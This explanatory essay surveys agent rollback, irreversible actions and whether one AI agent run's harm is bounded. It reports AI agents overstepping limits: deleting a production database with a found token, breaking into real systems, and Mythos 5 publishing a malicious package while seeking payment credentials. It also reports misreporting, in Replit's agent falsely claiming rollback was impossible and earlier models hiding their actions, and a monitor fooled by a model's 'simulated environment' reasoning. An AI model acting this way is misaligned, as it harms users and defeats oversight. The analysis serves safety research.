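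Without the summary, the agent would forget its mistake after a rewind and might repeat it. People who investigate the mistake also need a record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that rolling back some ordinary file systems discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. The paper's system, YoloFS, keeps the abandoned changes in a journal, so a user can restore the files and still see what the agent did to them.

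### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Rewinding an agent can cause a new irreversible action if the agent repeats something it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the money. It then contacts a confirmation service that Bob controls, whose faulty reply crashes the agent. The agent's software restores it to a point before the transfer, so it sends the money again.

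Banks and payment services usually detect a repeated request by its reference number. An ordinary program that saved the number would reuse it, but a restored model rewrites the request with a new number. The bank then processes two separate payments, and Bob receives $1,000 instead of $500.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running a small open model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten runs without one. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems for all 12 agent products and frameworks they surveyed, so the problem doesn't depend on a dishonest payee.

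A rewind can also restore a single-use approval that an agent has already used. In another test, an agent used a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After a rewind, it had the approval again, with no memory of having used it, and could delete a different customer's data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

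ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the agent's memory. After the agent was restored, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment again, ACRFence would return the recorded answer without paying. If the amount or recipient differed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new line of work.

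Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the proposal in March 2026, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. In August, *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume after an interruption and presented a working repair. For payments, a simpler precaution is to have ordinary code create and save the reference number before the agent starts, so that a restored agent uses the same number and the bank recognises the repeat.

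### Following one action with another

When restoring a saved state can't undo an action, a compensating action may. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, pair each tool with one that reverses its effects, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Their software logs every call the agent makes. If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software runs the paired actions in reverse order, since a later step may depend on an earlier one.

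In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, but in none of three with the more capable GPT-5.4. An ordinary agent never managed it, even with written instructions on how to recover. Three attempts are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that even a simple cancellation can go wrong. Perera and colleagues let a model work out which tool reverses which. A developer can avoid mistakes in that step by listing the pairs in advance.

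RAC also assumes that a tool with no known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless tools, such as one that prints text, wouldn't cause constant errors. But an email tool has no compensating action either, so RAC would skip it and could still report a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating an unknown tool as R4 is safer. RAC is designed mainly for steps that fail, whereas the deletion at PocketOS succeeded.

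Many mistakes have no ready-made remedy, so someone has to work out a repair. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgements from people comparing repair plans for imagined accidents. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, though two people judging the same pair often disagreed.

That preference is reasonable for a broken settings file but risky after a leak. If an agent has installed malicious software, disconnecting the computer quickly stops the immediate harm, but any stolen passwords still work until someone changes them. Li and colleagues trained a model on the judgements to choose between an agent's repair plans. Human judges rated the resulting repairs 120 points above the unaided agent's on the Elo scale used in chess, which means they preferred the model's choices in about two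 thirds of comparisons.

The agent that made a mistake may not be the best one to fix it. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a serious error usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. A company can reduce this risk by having the agent stop after a destructive mistake and letting a person choose the repair.

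### What stays done

Restoring saved state can't recall a message that someone has read, reverse a final payment or undo a disclosure. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents offered any kind of rollback, and that even fewer offered rollback of outside effects like these.

Stopping an agent halfway can leave the user with a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat for a tenant. The letting agency's own agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The tenant's data is safe, but the tenant loses the deposit because the application is incomplete. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the monitor should first have explained the choice to the tenant, who might have negotiated with the agency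 or preferred to share the documents.

Bhatia and Neuman also suggest that easy recovery could make developers careless. A developer who knows that the system can reverse most mistakes may let the agent guess more often, even before the few actions that nobody can reverse. They haven't measured this, and researchers still dispute whether seatbelts make drivers take more risks in a similar way. Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every rollback against the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses.

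## Whether the harm one run can do is bounded

Nothing suggests that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had any aim beyond its task. Most such agents with ordinary permissions can probably do only limited damage, because their runs soon end, their credentials reach only some systems, and people can repair what they break. But this limit comes mainly from the permissions, and a few kinds of permission remove it.

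### The case for a limit

An agent whose aims end with its run has no reason to prepare for a later run or to interfere when people restore a backup. Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems partly supports this. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, yet Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. But Anthropic had also seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally hidden what they were doing.

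The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a stronger version that doesn't depend on the agent's aims. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect organisations to trust AI systems with important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything more serious.

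A system that passes these trials still faces the financial controls and safety rules that limit human employees. Narayanan and Kapoor would add least privilege, reversible actions and circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They think market pressure favours such controls, and point out that Waymo, a cautious driverless-car company, outlasted less careful rivals. For accidents that happen anyway, they rely on resilience, a society's or organisation's capacity to withstand harm and adapt.

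The weakest part of this case is the expectation that trust comes before access. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that allowed it to delete the production database, although nobody there had decided to trust an agent with that database.

Trials also give little information about rare errors. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a drastic error, its owner can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, the rate could still be about 0.3% after a thousand clean runs, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

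AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. One is that outside controls are enough without alignment, which means training a model to have the aims its developers intend. Another is that safety concerns will slow adoption, perhaps by decades. Evidence from coding agents supports the critics on adoption, since many Claude Code users already skip permission prompts.

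Resilience is also partly a proposal, and society can't yet count on the parts it hasn't built. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*) call resilience the most neglected defence and say that institutions need serious reform.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only the AI's average behaviour over a long time matters, and developers can retrain it before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can matter a great deal.

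Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI makes *T* decisions in sequence. The most that one decision can cost, assuming good behaviour afterwards, is *ρ*. The AI makes *k* further decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results of the first. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

This total would grow only tenfold over a hundred times as many decisions, so the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. Christiano argues that ordinary training methods should achieve this if developers can score decisions correctly, though he has no proof for neural networks.

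The product *ρk* is the most damage the AI can do before retraining. Suppose an agent sorts customer complaints, its worst mistake costs $20, and it makes 10,000 decisions between updates. Then *ρk* is $200,000, which a large company could survive. If someone gives the same model a token that can delete a $50 million database, *ρk* rises to $500 billion. That is more than the company could lose, so the guarantee becomes useless.

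Christiano split alignment into "low stakes and handling catastrophes" and began with low stakes, the half he could define. He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes, and he warned that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate through many small changes that nobody understands.

A reader argues in a review below the post that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes half of the problem. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this some support, since GPT-6 Astra took about half as many seriously unwanted actions as its predecessor. But retraining a model doesn't restore someone's work once the only copy is lost.

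The stakes also depend on whose losses count. The choice of which volume to delete could have put PocketOS out of business, but it mattered little to the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with society, so they can be right about the limit even if individual companies face ruin.

### Short runs and narrow permissions

An agent with an account-wide token can delete everything in the account within a minute, so a time limit on the run would hardly have helped PocketOS. An agent that can only read one folder can't delete anything, even if it runs for a month.

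Short runs limit some kinds of harm. They stop an agent from repeating a wrong payment all weekend or slowly transferring data for months. Once the run is over, people can also repair the damage without the agent undoing their work.

But an agent can greatly expand what it is able to do within a single run. To publish its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, and registering one required a phone number. According to Anthropic, the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It did this to finish one exercise, so even a goal that lasts only one run can lead an agent to seek money and accounts.

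### A hundred errors a day

Suppose one run in a million ends in a drastic error, and people start 100 million runs of the same model each day. The expected number of errors is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 a day

or 36,500 a year. Both inputs are assumptions, but they show how a very reliable agent can still fail somewhere every quarter of an hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A run isn't a flight hour, but at one error per billion runs, the same traffic would produce one error every ten days.

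If each error costs $50,000, the total is $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. That is five cents per run, so an insurer could cover it for a small fee. Each victim can also get help from a bank, a cloud provider or colleagues whose systems still work. The developer can study one day's errors and start preventing similar ones the next day.

A single catastrophe with the same annual cost would instead fall entirely on one organisation, and few could survive it. If it also disabled the people and systems needed for repairs, recovery might be impossible. Developers could learn from it only after the harm had occurred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore treats safety as a separate part of reliability. Safety requires the worst outcome to remain acceptable, however rarely the agent fails.

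The hundred errors a day resemble ordinary accidents only if they happen independently. In that case, the daily number would nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they share a cause, the same daily average over a year could mean no errors on 364 days and 36,500 on the remaining one. Railway's engineers recovered PocketOS's database, but they could hardly have recovered thousands of databases at once.

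Errors by one model are likely to share causes, because its runs all use the same weights and often involve similar situations. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, and four separate runs attacked the company. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. GPT-5.6's mistaken deletions of home folders also followed a common pattern.

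An average error rate can therefore hide a situation in which the model nearly always fails. The number of errors per day is

*E* = *N* × *q* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of runs, *q* is the share that meet the dangerous situation, and *p* is the chance of an error in that situation. If *p* is 80% and one run in 800,000 meets the situation, 100 million runs produce 100 errors. Now suppose an update to a popular tool creates the same situation in one run in 1,000. The number of errors jumps to 80,000 a day, although the model hasn't changed. (The 80% comes from a hacking exercise and serves only as an illustration.)

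Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Mistakes the model makes without an attacker can likewise recur across those applications.

Repetition does make a fault easier to detect. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes how Anthropic relies on this in its argument about reversible threats. A model inclined to cause harm would probably try several times, and many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its agents. Anthropic would probably notice at least one and respond in time.

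If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, it catches at least one of *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* at 30%, it catches at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time, but a single attempt only 30%. The 97% figure would be lower if several attempts fell in the same blind spot. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

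Anthropic argues that it would probably stop irreversible threats before they caused catastrophic harm. But it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, The Next Web reports.

### Effects that continue after the run

Some of what an agent starts can continue after the agent is stopped. Other companies' systems later installed the package that Mythos 5 published. An agent can leave behind a scheduled job, or saved instructions that later runs follow, as happened when agents at one software vendor published screenshots. The pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's risk report include hidden weaknesses in code and corrupted training data, either of which could affect future models long after the original run.

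How far an effect spreads depends on how many further effects each one causes. Call this average *r*. If *r* stays below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 / (1 − *r*)

An *r* of 0.5 gives a total of two, and an *r* of 0.9 gives ten. When *r* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the effect can keep spreading until it runs out of targets or someone intervenes. If each copy of a program makes two more, there are over two million copies after 20 rounds.

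Computer worms spread in this way, and society survived them. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with better software, automated testing, faster security updates and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers or the internet. These measures reduced *r* in the formula.

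This is good evidence that society can recover from harm that spreads by itself, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. During the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The remedy worked because engineers could repair the infected machines, but a leak can't be repaired in the same way.

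### Which permissions would let a loss spread

Most of the documented losses were limited to one person or organisation, sometimes including its customers. Examples are Grigorev's course platform, Baude's lecture notes and the tokens that Pash's agent gave away. The PocketOS loss also affected the rental firms that used its software. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, but only at one company.

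The exposed screenshots came from hundreds of organisations, but through many separate runs. The package by Mythos 5 is the clearest case of one run reaching many outsiders, and it could have spread much further if ordinary users had relied on it.

Public records can't show exactly how common losses affecting many people or companies are. The incident registry by Kumar and colleagues counts each event once, however many victims it had. The pattern so far also reflects the permissions these agents held, which mostly covered the property of one person or company, while the permissions in the table cover more than that.

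| Permission | How one action could harm many people |
|---|---|
| Publishing updates to a widely used package | Many programs install the new version automatically |
| Changing settings for all of a cloud provider's customers | The change can reach every region within seconds |
| Sending commands to devices that belong to many people | One wrong command could erase data on all of them |
| Starting agents or scheduled jobs with broad access | They can continue after the original run ends |
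| Changing the code or data used to train a model | Every run of the new model may have the same fault |
| Opening a leading model's weights and sending files out | Strangers could run copies that the owner can't shut down |
| Ordering DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen | A dangerous organism made from it could spread |

Some people need permissions that affect many organisations to do their ordinary work. The maintainer of a popular package needs to publish updates, and an engineer at a cloud provider may need to change global settings. An agent using either person's login could affect thousands of organisations in one short run.

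Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend decentralisation. Dividing the devices among ten companies would limit what one command could erase, but it would help much less if all ten used the same model and it made the same mistake at each company.
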